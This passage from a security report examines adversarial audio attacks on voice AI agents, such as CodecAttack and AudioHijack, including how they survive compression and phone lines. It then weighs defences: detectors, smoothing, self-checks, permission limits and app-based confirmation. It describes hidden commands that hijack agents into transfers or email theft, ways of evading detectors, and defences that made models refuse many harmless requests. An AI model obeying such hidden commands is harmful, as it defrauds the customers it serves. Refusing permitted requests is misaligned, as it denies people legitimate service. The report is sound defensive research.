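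Opus at 16 kbps was much more disruptive. It cut the attack's success rate on banking speech with Qwen2-Audio from 88% to 10%. Only one combination in the table stayed above 50%.

The music tasks were probably easier because the attacker needed only a short verdict. In a separate test with three music clips, targets of up to eight words worked reliably at 24 kbps and above. Success declined at 15 to 20 words and collapsed at 32. A banking command also has to be exact, down to the last digit of a PIN. This may explain why Audio Flamingo 3 was hard to attack on banking speech but as easy to attack as the other models on music.

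The attack also succeeded less often when the changes were smaller. When the researchers halved the limit on changes to the latent numbers, the success rate on banking speech after Opus compression at 64 kbps fell from 80% to 48% for Qwen2-Audio, from 76% to 30% for Qwen2.5-Omni, and from 40% to 4% for Audio Flamingo 3.

Roh and colleagues repeated the copyright attack on Qwen2.5-Omni with 19 clips, replacing EnCodec with two other neural codecs, Mimi and DAC. Before compression, the attack succeeded on 7 clips with each, compared with all 19 for EnCodec. The successful Mimi attacks survived nearly every kind of compression, while the number of successful DAC attacks fell to 2 at 24 and 32 kbps and to none at 16 kbps. The results suggest that the principle isn't specific to EnCodec, but they are weak support for a general rule because the attack failed on 12 of the 19 clips with each alternative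 codec even before compression.

### The puzzle of AAC

AAC nearly eliminated the attack on English speech with two of the three models, while most of the attacks that had worked on music still worked. Roh and colleagues attribute this to masking, arguing that music has more bass than speech and that AAC preserves whatever the bass masks. Codecs usually do the opposite and store masked sounds less accurately.

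With Qwen2-Audio, AAC at 128 kbps cut the number of successes from 23 to 2 on English interviews, but only from 7 to 5 on Mandarin interviews. The Mandarin result also doesn't fit a simple split between speech and music.

On banking speech with Qwen2-Audio, the attack's success rate was 2% at every AAC bitrate from 64 to 192 kbps, but 74% with MP3 at 64 kbps. If AAC was discarding the attack's alteration to the audio to save space, higher bitrates should have helped the attack. Some fixed effect of the AAC software, such as a small shift in time, might explain the pattern, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

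Roh and colleagues also offer a measure, R, to predict when AAC will defeat the attack. It uses the distance between two recordings as the model's audio encoder represents them, and divides the shift that AAC causes by the shift that the attack causes:

R = (distance between the altered recording before and after AAC) ÷ (distance between the altered recording and the original).

If the attack shifts the encoding by 10 units and AAC then shifts it by 1, R is 0.1. A larger R means compression disturbs the encoding more, relative to the attack. The table lists the paper's values of R beside the corresponding success rates, which use the AI check for music.

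| Model and recordings | R at 64 kbps | Success at 64 kbps | R at 128 kbps | Success at 128 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, bank speech | 0.141 | 2% | 0.103 | 2% |
| Qwen2-Audio, music | 0.088 | 47.5% | 0.060 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, bank speech | 0.093 | 54% | 0.072 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, music | 0.066 | 42.5% | 0.047 | 65% |

According to the paper, the attack works when R is at most 0.09 and fails above it. But Qwen2.5-Omni's R for banking speech at 64 kbps is 0.093, and the attack succeeded in 54% of those cases. A limit of 0.10 would fit the table, but only because every failure comes from one model and one task. With so few values, many other measures would separate the failures equally well.

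R is also poor at predicting how successful an attack will be. For Qwen2.5-Omni at 64 kbps, R is lower for music than for banking speech, so the attack should have done better on music, but it did worse on music (42.5%) than on banking speech (54%).

Roh and colleagues extend the explanation to Audio Flamingo 3, saying that its failures on banking speech also lie above the limit, but they never measured R for that model because they couldn't extract its encodings. An R of 0.103 means that AAC shifted the encoding only about a tenth as far as the attack had. Such a small shift might still stop the attack if it went in a particularly damaging direction, but R measures only distance.

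### What the 85.5% average covers

The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 85.5% on Opus "at moderate bitrates", across three scenarios and three models. That figure doesn't match the full results. At 64 kbps and above, the attack's success rate was only 40 to 48% against Audio Flamingo 3 on banking speech, and it didn't exceed 30% against any model on Mandarin interviews.

It does exactly match the average of four numbers from the controlled comparison, which covers banking speech and Qwen2-Audio alone:

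(80 + 86 + 88 + 88) ÷ 4 = 85.5.

This is probably where the headline figure came from. The attack's average success rate across all three models and all five sets of recordings, using Opus at 64, 128 and 192 kbps, is about 71%. Leaving out the Mandarin interviews raises it to about 83%, which is close to the headline figure. But that average hides the contrast between music, where the attack nearly always worked, and Audio Flamingo 3 on speech, where it usually failed. A bank should look at the results for its own kind of audio and model. An 80% success rate on Qwen2-Audio is just as serious even though the overall average is lower.

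### Later work

Several later papers test parts of the argument, but none repeats CodecAttack. The most relevant is *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its attack also changes a compact representation of speech and then rebuilds the sound, but it uses a speech model's internal features instead of a codec's latent numbers. The researchers prepared every attack on an undefended version of Whisper and then added defences. The figures are errors per hundred words of English.

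| Attack | No defence | High frequencies removed | WaveGuard's distortion | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Simple waveform attack (PGD) | 61.1 | 16.3 | 15.5 | 8.4 |
| Stronger waveform attack (VMI-FGSM) | 78.8 | 42.0 | 55.4 | 42.4 |
| Changed speech features | 75.4 | 68.4 | 57.0 | 70.9 |

AudioPure, which uses a generative model to clean the sound, nearly halved the errors from the stronger waveform attack but barely affected the attack on speech features. This result supports the idea that changes to a speech representation are harder to remove, and unlike the CodecAttack comparison, it takes into account each attack's success before any defence. But the speech-feature attack's advantage almost disappeared against WaveGuard's distortion. Liao and colleagues also aimed only to cause errors, and none of the defences in the table was an ordinary codec.

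Altering a sound's latent representation doesn't always give an attacker more control than altering its waveform. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) altered sounds in DAC's latent representation. They made a speaker verifier match a voice to a chosen person in 99.8% of attempts. But they made a classifier detect a chosen one-word command in only 77.7% of attempts, compared with 93.6% for the best waveform method. They did not test whether their alterations survived compression.

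Attackers may not need a latent representation to get past such defences, as Carlini and Wagner's success against MP3 suggested. Zhang and colleagues change the waveform directly, targeting features that many speech models share, and report that their attack withstands denoising and other audio transformations.

*Never Stop Speaking* (2026) reports that lossy compression can still weaken its attack, which tries to keep a speech model talking. The paper warns that an attacker who knows about the compression could prepare for it, as Roh and colleagues did.

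## Would such an attack work on a real telephone call?

Roh and colleagues describe an attacker who phones a bank's voice agent, but they never sent CodecAttack's recordings over a telephone line. They list G.711 among the codecs that might carry such a call, but tested only Opus, MP3 and AAC. Their results apply most directly to a call made inside a bank's app, which usually travels as Opus. Even with Opus, the attack was much less successful at the low bitrates typical of calls.

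A call to the bank's phone number passes through different equipment. The attacker would also need a copy of the model the bank uses, and the bank's software would have to carry out any command that model generates.

### What a telephone line does to speech

A traditional telephone line carries sound from about 300 Hz to 3.4 kHz. In *The Voice on the Line*, Zolkepli (2026) reconstructed such a line from a recording of the audio a deployed voice agent received on a call. Zolkepli filtered speech to that range, reduced it to 8,000 samples a second and encoded it with mu-law, one of the two versions of G.711. Zolkepli then converted the result back to 16,000 samples a second and added faint, steady noise above the speech band, as in the original recording. A model at the end of this line receives audio in its usual format, but the upper half of the frequency range contains only noise.

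Many voice agents also clean up the sound before they process it. Zolkepli used the rebuilt line to test voice isolators, programs that try to keep the caller's voice and remove everything else. The table shows how many words a speech recogniser got right in calls from six people in noisy places such as a restaurant and a bus.

| Processing | Wideband audio | Phone line |
|---|---|---|
| No isolator | 245 | 220 |
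| Small isolator | 204 | 120 |
| Large isolator | 225 | 150 |

On the phone line, the small isolator made the recogniser miss nearly half the words it would otherwise have got right. On quiet phone calls it made almost no difference, with 226 correct words against 230. The sample is small and the line comes from a single recording, so results may differ on other lines.

Zolkepli did not test any attacks. An isolator that removes so much of a legitimate caller's speech could also ruin a hidden command, which depends on fine detail. But an attacker can feed a recording straight into a call without background noise, and the isolator might then leave most of it intact. It might still remove the alteration that carries the command, treating it as noise.

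Real calls suffer further damage that the rebuilt line leaves out, such as lost packets. A call from a mobile phone may start in the AMR codec, then change to G.711 between phone companies and to Opus on its way to the model. Some lines also transmit nothing while the caller pauses, so any part of an alteration that falls in a pause might disappear. In one set of call-centre recordings that Zolkepli used, 51% of the 10-millisecond slices were completely silent.

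Some mobile calls carry a wider range of frequencies, up to about 7 kHz, using the AMR-WB codec, provided that both phones and the networks between them support it.

### An estimate from the frequencies

The CodecAttack paper gives enough detail to infer roughly what a phone line would remove, but nobody has checked that inference against a real call.

Roh and colleagues found 88.4% of the alteration's energy below 4 kHz, which favours survival on a narrowband line. But much of that energy may be too low for a telephone. One of their measurements puts 33% of the total below 400 Hz, and another puts 42% there. They don't give the share below 300 Hz, where traditional lines weaken sound. A pessimistic assumption is that the line removes everything below 400 Hz as well as everything above 4 kHz. Using the higher measurement, the share left would be

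88.4 − 42 = 46.4%.

If the line removed no low frequencies, 88.4% would remain. The true figure probably lies between the two, minus a little for the sound lost between 3.4 and 4 kHz. Even the lower figure is a loss of only about 3 dB, and the speech would lose some low frequencies too. The rounding in G.711 is probably too fine to erase a change with a quarter of the speech's power.

However, an alteration can fail after losing only part of its energy. In the jailbreak experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues, removing one of eight frequency bands stopped most attacks. The CodecAttack test condition closest to a telephone call is Opus at 16 kbps, which Roh and colleagues say cuts off sound at about 4 kHz. At that setting, the attack on banking speech succeeded in at most 36% of cases, depending on the model. Opus at 16 kbps also stores the remaining sound much more coarsely than G.711 does,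 so these results can't show how much the cutoff alone weakened the attack.

AAC's unexplained effect on the banking attacks is another reason for caution, because an untested codec could behave like MP3 or like AAC. But an attacker could prepare recordings for a phone line, as the researchers did for Opus. Only a test with real calls, over both G.711 and the mobile codecs, can show whether this preparation would overcome the codecs' effects.

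### Alterations that survived a phone network

At least some deliberate changes to speech survive real telephone networks. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes a method intended to help dissidents evade automated surveillance of their calls. The method removes parts of the sound that people hardly need but speech recognisers rely on. It still caused recognition mistakes after the sound had crossed a mobile network, with its codec conversions, uneven delays and lost packets. It does not require the recogniser's weights, because it exploits early processing steps that most recognisers share.

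An attacker using this method can't choose what the recogniser writes in place of the spoken words. The paper's title comes from a system that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. Such errors can help a speaker hide from surveillance, but an attacker can't use them to order a transfer to a particular account.

Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, did aim for a specific result. They altered synthetic speech in a customer's voice to pass both a speaker verifier and a detector of synthetic speech. They prepared the audio on models they had trained themselves, again without the target's weights, and report success over a telephone network. Their highest success rate without access to the target was 93.57%, but that figure is for the attack in general, not for phone calls.

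To pass these checks, an attacker needs two favourable yes-or-no decisions from the systems. A hidden command has to control every word of a sentence, so a phone line may disrupt it much more easily.

| Work | What the attacker controls | Tested over a phone network? | Needs the target's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roh and colleagues | A chosen sentence | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | A chosen reply or tool call | No | Yes, or those of a close relative |
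| Abdullah and colleagues | Only that the transcript is wrong | Yes | No |
| Kassis and Hengartner | Acceptance as a particular customer | Yes | No |

### Which agents an attacker could prepare for

CodecAttack requires the weights of the model that answers the phone. Recordings that Roh and colleagues prepared for one of their three models did not work on the other two, even between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, which come from the same developer. The researchers suggest that preparing one recording against several models at once might help, but they haven't tried it.

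AudioHijack carried over from downloaded models to the versions that Microsoft and Mistral run for customers. An attacker may not need access to the exact system if it is closely related to a public one. Some companies that sell voice agents publish such models. Chen and colleagues point to Ultravox, which offers real-time voice calls and has released an open model that can use tools. AudioHijack worked on that open model, but the researchers did not attack Ultravox's own service.

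The risk to phone lines in general depends on how many agents run on models like these. Yelp Host uses GPT-Live-1, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, so neither attack could target it directly. An attacker also has to find out which model a company uses, and a recording prepared for that model could become useless if the company switches to another.

A cascaded system also limits CodecAttack, which controls what an audio language model says in reply. In a cascade, the altered sound can only change the transcript, and the language model still writes its own reply. A dishonest caller gains little from changing the transcript, because he could say the same words aloud and face the same identity checks.

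Changing the transcript is more useful to an attacker when the recording comes from someone other than the assistant's user. For example, if an assistant transcribes voicemail and acts on it, a stranger could leave a message that sounds like a wrong number but produces a different transcript. The assistant would be acting for the victim, with access to the victim's accounts. The attack would still have to work on audio sent over a phone line.

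### How audible the changes are, and who would hear them

CodecAttack's alterations are much louder than AudioHijack's. The original speech is about four times as powerful as CodecAttack's change (5.8 dB) and about 850 times as powerful as AudioHijack's (29.3 dB).

However, AudioHijack's figure leaves out the added echo, while CodecAttack's counts every difference from the original recording. Measuring both against the original recordings would narrow the gap, though neither paper shows by how much.

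Software ratings of sound quality support the same conclusion, with the same caveat. CodecAttack's banking clips scored about 1.7, compared with 3.16 for AudioHijack's speech. On a measure of how easily people can understand the words, where 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.90 and 0.92. A listener would probably understand the banking request in a CodecAttack recording but notice the distortion.

Roh and colleagues accept that their changes are audible. They argue that the changes must be audible to survive compression, because an alteration with near-perfect sound quality would have to use frequencies that codecs discard. If they are right, AudioHijack's subtler changes may be more likely to fail on a phone line.

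On an automated bank line, there may be nobody to notice the distortion during the call, because the caller is the attacker and the agent doesn't flag poor audio unless its developers have programmed it to. Staff might listen later, but they could easily blame a bad connection. Kassis and Hengartner assume that a person will eventually examine a suspicious transaction, either before the bank approves it or after the customer disputes it, so they required their altered speech to sound like the customer. The CodecAttack experiments did not include this requirement, so a recording that controlled the agent could still reveal the fraud in an investigation.

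### From a chosen sentence to a completed transfer

The CodecAttack experiments checked only the wording of the model's replies. Roh and colleagues argue that a reply exactly matching the attacker's target sentence corresponds to a voice agent carrying out the injected action, but this is true only if the system treats that sentence as a tool call. If an agent says "your transfer is confirmed" without calling the transfer tool, no money has moved.

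In AudioHijack's calendar attack on Voxtral Mini, Chen and colleagues found the attacker's chosen text in 89% of replies, but the model completed both tool calls correctly in only 59% of trials. With Ultravox, both figures were 95%. Because the gap depends on the model, CodecAttack's success rates can't be converted into a rate of completed transfers.

The CodecAttack experiments did not test whether an attacker could make an agent disclose a customer's real PIN. The attack makes a model produce words the attacker chose in advance, including any digits, so he would learn nothing about the real PIN by making the agent recite one. To steal it, he would need the agent to look up the customer's PIN and read it out without his knowing the digits beforehand.

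A phone call is also a conversation, in which the agent usually speaks first, asks for identification and may interrupt. Each CodecAttack recording took about eight minutes to prepare on a powerful graphics processor, so an attacker couldn't make a new one in reply to an unexpected question. He would have to prepare recordings beforehand and hope they fit. The model's input also includes everything said earlier in the call, and Chen and colleagues found that recordings prepared for a single request often failed with others. Roh and colleagues report no test of the same recording in different conversations.

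Even if the model produces a valid request, the bank's software can still reject it. A hidden command could make a model send a transfer request, but it couldn't supply the session token that the restricted version of Aegis required. The attack is much more dangerous where the model itself decides whether a caller has passed the identity check, because the attacker then needs to control only that decision.

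### Attacks outside the laboratory

The papers by Roh and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues report experiments, and neither describes a criminal using a hidden command against a live service. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since neither group was looking for cases.

A company might also not recognise such an attack, because its logs could look normal. To find the cause, investigators would need the audio exactly as the model received it and access to the same version of the model.

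Criminals also have easier methods. The people who took over Instagram accounts asked Meta's assistant for access, and those who attacked Marks & Spencer phoned a helpdesk and pretended to be employees. Neither group needed to know which model was in use or how the audio was compressed.

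## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

A company can try to stop an attack at any point between the sound arriving and the agent acting on it. Early on, it can clean the audio or look for signs of tampering. It can also restrict what the agent can do, which helps even when nobody has noticed the attack.

The early defences are harder to judge because attackers can tailor attacks to them. MP3 compression and WaveGuard both looked much stronger before researchers tried such attacks, and few newer defences have been tested this way.

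### Looking for tampering in the audio

Chen and colleagues tested WaveGuard's method against their own attack, AudioHijack. An audio language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so instead of comparing transcripts, they compared the probabilities the model gave to its possible next words before and after each distortion. They scored each detector by how often it rated a recording altered by the attack as more suspicious than an ordinary one. Guessing would score 50%, and all four distortions they tried scored below 60%.

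The researchers suggest that the distortions left AudioHijack's artificial echo largely intact, but they didn't try rebuilding the sound from a Mel spectrogram, which had held up best against attackers who had prepared for WaveGuard.

A second detector hid part of the recording from the model and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. This worked better, with scores of 71 to 85%. But when it was set so that its two error rates were equal, it missed 21 to 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless recordings.

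Ordinary compression adds no overhead, but it is no substitute for other defences. Roh and colleagues conclude that it is better understood as an attack surface than as a defence.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who play a spoken command while the user is talking. The software separates the two voices, compares the speakers and transcribes the quieter voice. It blocks the request only if that voice is loud enough, seems to belong to someone else and contains meaningful words.

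Across ten versions of the attack, the defence cut the average success rate from 49% to 14%. Ultrasonic commands still succeeded 34% of the time, and commands in a foreign language 29%. An attacker who plays back or clones the user's voice may get past the speaker comparison. The defence also has no second voice to separate when the caller is the attacker, or when a single altered voice carries a hidden command.

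The software's false alarm rate depends on the background noise. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of ordinary requests in the noise of a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. An assistant that listens to meetings would therefore be one of the hardest to protect this way. The paper suggests asking the user to confirm doubtful requests, but notes that frequent questions would make the assistant less useful.

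### Training a model to tolerate small changes

A developer can train the model to react less to small changes in the sound, instead of filtering it. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) applies this method to an agent similar to Moshi, which listens and speaks at the same time.

During training, they added random noise to both the waveform and the codec's latent representation. They matched the waveform noise to the estimated limit of human hearing at each frequency. They made the latent noise strongest in the directions in which ordinary speech varies most, because an alteration that survives the codec's rounding is likely to lie in those directions. They then penalised the model for responding differently to the noisy and clean versions. This approach, called smoothing, doesn't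 require developers to create attacks during training.

The researchers compared it with other defences. Their simulated attackers had the model's weights, knew about each defence and prepared for it. The first three columns after the name give attack success rates for sound sent directly to the model, and the fourth covers sound played in a simulated room. The last column shows errors per hundred words when there was no attack.

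| Defence | Chosen response | Silenced agent | Jailbreak | Chosen response, in a room | Errors without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 46.3% | 7.4 |
| Noise-removal software | 53.7% | 49.2% | 44.6% | 18.9% | 7.9 |
| Training with plain random noise | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 21.7% | 8.3 |
| Smoothing applied to the input | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 15.2% | 9.8 |
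| Training on attacks | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 8.9 |
| The new smoothing method | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.7% | 7.7 |

The new method had the lowest attack success rates and the smallest increase in errors. It adds no delay to a conversation. Training took about 1.4 times as long as usual, compared with 3.4 times for training on attacks, but it still used 32 powerful graphics processors for about five days. A company that rents a model can't retrain it this way and would have to rely on the supplier.

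These are good results against prepared attackers, but the attackers had to keep their changes below the estimated limit of hearing, which a caller attacking an automated bank line doesn't have to do. CodecAttack's alterations are clearly audible, so the 8.3% may not apply to them. The people who designed the defence also ran the experiment, which covered only one model and English conversations.

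A second version of the method processes the same input 1,000 times with different random noise and chooses the most common result. If that result is the most common by a large enough margin, there is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size can change it.

Unfortunately, that size is very small. The researchers estimate that the guarantee extends to changes about 26 dB below the hearing limit, which is a twentieth of the amplitude they allowed their strongest attacks:

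10^(−26/20) = 0.05.

Even their weakest attacks could be twice as large as that, so the guarantee covers none of them. Running a model 1,000 times for each decision would also take far too much computation for most calls. The low success rates in the table come from the ordinary version, which has no guarantee.

### Screening what the caller says

Many companies already screen text, and the delay can be short. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents in general that returns only "allow" or "block". A typical check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten finished within about 61. A tool call added about a second in the freight company's test, so few callers would notice the filter's delay.

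A text filter can check only the transcript. AudioHijack's recordings contain no spoken command, so a separate speech recogniser may transcribe an altered sales presentation perfectly. The filter then approves the transcript while the audio language model prepares the attacker's email.

The company could also screen the model's reply and its tool calls, where the attacker's text does appear. But a fraudulent transfer can have the same wording as a genuine one, so a filter can't use the text alone to determine whether the customer wanted it. Cascaded systems have the same problem. Their filter checks the same transcript that the language model receives, so it can catch a suspicious command but may approve one that seems routine.

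Some newer filters examine the sound itself. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the voice-security company Emvo. The detector uses the part of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser that turns sound into numbers, averages those numbers over the whole clip, and passes the result to a small classifier. The classifier can finish before the transcript is ready, and it has access to whispering or vocal stress, which text leaves out.

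In a test on 947 clips, VoiceSHIELD missed 7 of 300 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones. It took 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor and 250 to 300 milliseconds on a laptop without one. Actors recorded all the clips in English in a studio. Four of the seven misses had loud background noise, and the single false alarm involved a non-native accent and overlapping speech, all of which are common in calls to contact centres. Ranjan and colleagues say they haven't measured how well it works with telephone audio.

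The averaging could also be a weakness. It emphasises whatever continues throughout a clip, so a brief command in a long recording might have little effect on the result.

VoiceSHIELD did much worse in a test by researchers outside Emvo. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a written instruction telling the model to be careful. The researchers gave ten downloadable models 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. The table gives average rates across the models.

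| Test | No defence | VoiceSHIELD | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak spoken outright | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Harmful request inside a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Many attempts, varying the voice | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Many attempts, distorting the sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

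VoiceSHIELD stopped almost every openly spoken jailbreak but had little effect on attackers who kept changing the voice. The written instruction worked against all five attacks, but it also made the agent refuse nearly half the harmless requests. A company that compared only the attack success rates would choose the instruction and then lose a large share of its honest callers.

With VoiceSHIELD, refusals of harmless requests rose by 13.6 percentage points, although its false-alarm rate in Emvo's own test was about 0.15%. The harmless requests in this benchmark deliberately resemble the harmful ones in topic, so a shop's customers would probably trigger fewer refusals. Buyers should still ask for results on difficult harmless speech. *AudioGuard* (2026) describes another filter for sound and words, tested on 4,275 unsafe and 4,275 difficult harmless examples in English. Its designers kept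 only examples on which all three human reviewers agreed, which removed the ambiguous cases that cause trouble in practice.

Speed figures need similar care. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, VoiceSHIELD's own check took 0.14 seconds. The written instruction seemed to cut the time for requests that all ten models answered from 6.3 to 4.5 seconds, but the answers were shorter, and only two requests got an answer from all ten models with the instruction, compared with 23 without it. *AudioGuard* times its own filter on a local processor and its commercial rivals over the internet, so part of any difference is network delay.

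Feng and colleagues tested jailbreaks, not hidden commands to move money. None of their attackers used the models' weights to tailor an attack to a defence, so a determined attacker could do better than the table suggests.

### Asking the model to check itself

Chen and colleagues also tested a defence against AudioHijack that leaves the audio unchanged. They gave Voxtral Mini a warning with two examples, one of an ordinary exchange and one of a hijacked exchange. This cut the attack success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. It helped more against the other two, malicious links and refusals of ordinary requests.

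Next, they asked the model to compare its reply with the user's request and report any mismatch. This self-check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary exchanges. It was better at detecting openly malicious replies than sabotage. If an attack makes the model claim that it can't hear a recording, the reply still looks like an honest answer to the request. A self-check also requires the model to run again, which delays the agent's speech or actions.

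Both methods rely on the judgement of the model under attack. The recordings were made without either defence in mind, so an attacker who knew about the defences might reduce even these modest benefits.

### Inspecting the model's attention

AudioHijack diverts the model's attention from the user's request to the recording, so Chen and colleagues measured the difference in attention between the two at many points inside the model. They reduced these measurements to a few numbers and trained a simple classifier on them.

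The classifier caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. When the researchers weakened AudioHijack's effect on the model's attention to avoid detection, the classifier caught only 69% of attacks, and 90% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. This change lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

The most promising of the detectors tested compares the model's attention to a recording with its attention to a separate request, which requires access to the model's internal calculations. A company that runs Voxtral Mini on its own computers could use this method, but one that rents GPT-Live-1 could not unless OpenAI offered it as part of the service. The method may also be hard to apply to a bank's phone line, because when the attacker is the caller, the altered speech is itself the request and there is no separate request to compare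 it with.

### Ten attacks in 100,000 calls

A detector that works well in an experiment can be impractical when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agent takes 100,000 calls in a month and 10 of them contain hidden commands. The self-check would catch about 3 of the 10:

10 × 0.28 = 2.8.

It would also flag about 4,000 honest callers:

99,990 × 0.04 ≈ 4,000.

Staff would have to examine more than 1,400 calls for every attack they found. Checking all of the roughly 4,000 flagged calls, at two minutes each, would take about 133 hours. The company would still miss seven attacks, and it would lose 200 calls if one in twenty of the flagged callers hung up while waiting.

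The attention classifier's 98% looks much better, but that figure depends on how many of the test recordings were attacks. If half of them were, the classifier must have wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the ordinary recordings:

0.93 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.019.

The table applies the same reasoning to the other results, assuming that the detectors would perform on calls as they did in the experiments.

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 10 | Honest callers flagged |
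|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 3 | 4,000 |
| Hiding part of the recording, best result | 8 | 21,000 |
| Attention, unprepared attacker | 9 | 1,900 |
| Attention, prepared attacker | 7 | 7,700 |

In the third row, only about one flagged call in 200 is an attack, even though 98% of the flags were correct in the experiment. Detectors of synthetic speech have the same problem when fraud is rare.

A company can reduce false alarms by checking only risky requests. If 2,000 of the callers ask to pay someone new, and all 10 attacks are among them, the self-check flags about 80 honest callers instead of 4,000, but still misses seven of the 10 attacks. With so few risky requests, it could be practical to apply a stronger safeguard to all of them, without guessing which ones are suspicious.

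### Limiting what the agent can do

Permission limits, such as a cap on transfers or the restricted database access in Aegis, work regardless of how the attacker influenced the model. They take almost no time and cause no false alarms in the usual sense, but honest callers who want something the agent isn't allowed to do have to use the app or wait for staff.

Fixed limits suit a personal assistant less well, because it may need email for one task and a calendar for the next. Wang and colleagues review several systems that adjust permissions to the task. MiniScope works out which permissions a task requires and grants only those. IPIGuard plans the tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted material, then restricts the agent to that plan. Task Shield checks whether each tool call serves the user's stated purpose.

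Such a plan could have stopped AudioHijack's theft of calendar entries. A manager who asks for a summary of a supplier's recording doesn't need her assistant to send email, so the plan would not include that action. Even if the recording took full control of the model's reply, the software would reject the email.

This protection depends on making the plan only from the manager's own words. If her request and the recording reach the model as a single audio stream, the recording could also influence the plan. A safer design would take her request first and lock the permissions before opening the file. The method also does little against a dishonest caller to a bank, because the software would treat the caller's request as the task to protect.

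Strict plans can also block legitimate work. If the recording mentions a deadline and the manager then wants it in her calendar, the assistant needs a new permission. Wang and colleagues note that most of these controls were designed for text agents, and that the controls rarely account for who spoke or whether the person was addressing the agent. A system in a shared kitchen would need that information to decide whether a visitor may unlock the door.

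An agent's memory needs limits too. One system in the survey, PPMF, stores a record of each memory's source separately from the memory. When the agent proposes a risky action, the software checks whether the memories behind it came from a trusted source. A payment address that the assistant heard in a podcast would then not count as the user's instruction.

Permission limits can't prevent harm that comes from the agent's words alone, such as bad medical advice.

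### Confirming through a second channel

For actions that are hard to undo, the company can ask for approval somewhere the attacker's audio can't reach. For example, when a caller asks to pay a new recipient, the bank can send a notice to the customer's app showing the recipient's name, the account and the amount. The payment goes ahead only if the customer unlocks the phone and approves it.

The bank's payment software has to write that notice from the details of the transfer it is about to make. If the voice model wrote it, a hidden command could make the notice show one recipient while the transfer went to another. The approval should also apply only to that payment, so an attacker can't change the amount afterwards.

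Requiring the customer to approve a request by pressing a button in an app stops hidden commands, cloned voices and persuasive callers, because none of them can press the button. App approval is therefore much safer than a spoken confirmation on the call. It is also safer than a code sent by text message. If the customer has to read the code aloud, a fraudster who is talking to her on another line can persuade her to reveal it, and can then repeat it to the bank's agent.

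Approval in an app still fails if a thief has the unlocked phone or a fraudster convinces the customer that the payment is genuine. People who receive too many approval requests may accept them without reading, so a bank should reserve them for steps such as payments to new recipients and changes of address or phone number, and not send one for every balance enquiry.

The delay is longer than for any filter, perhaps ten seconds for someone with the app open and several minutes for someone who has to find a password. Some callers won't manage it at all, because they don't own a smartphone, have a disability that prevents them from using one, or are calling because they lost theirs. The bank needs another route for them, such as a branch visit or a call back to a number it has held for some time. That route has to be equally strict, or attackers will claim to have lost their phones.

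### What suppliers, standards bodies and the law ask for

Suppliers mostly recommend several layers of protection. OpenAI tells developers to check permissions and confirmations in their own software. Emvo advises companies that handle payments to set VoiceSHIELD to flag more calls, even though this raises more false alarms, and to send borderline cases to a person. It also recommends recording every score and warns against using the detector as the only safeguard.

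Independent guidance places more emphasis on controls at the end of the process. The *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a security non-profit's list of risks, recommends giving a model only the access it needs and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology classify codes sent by text message or phone call as a restricted method and call for organisations that use them to offer an alternative.

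Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, explicitly including adversarial examples. These are inputs designed to make a model err, such as hidden commands. Suppliers must take measures against such inputs "where appropriate", but the article sets no maximum attack success rate.

The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A voice agent that interviews applicants and scores their answers would therefore have to comply from December 2027. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by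 EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

Ordinary customer service isn't on the Annex III list, so an agent that tracks parcels, books tables or reads out a bank balance will normally fall outside Article 15. Coverage depends more on the agent's purpose than on the industry. A bank's agent would be covered if it assessed whether a caller could have a loan, and so would a health service's agent that sorted emergency calls by urgency. When companies outside the high-risk rules handle personal data, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, still requires security appropriate to the risk.
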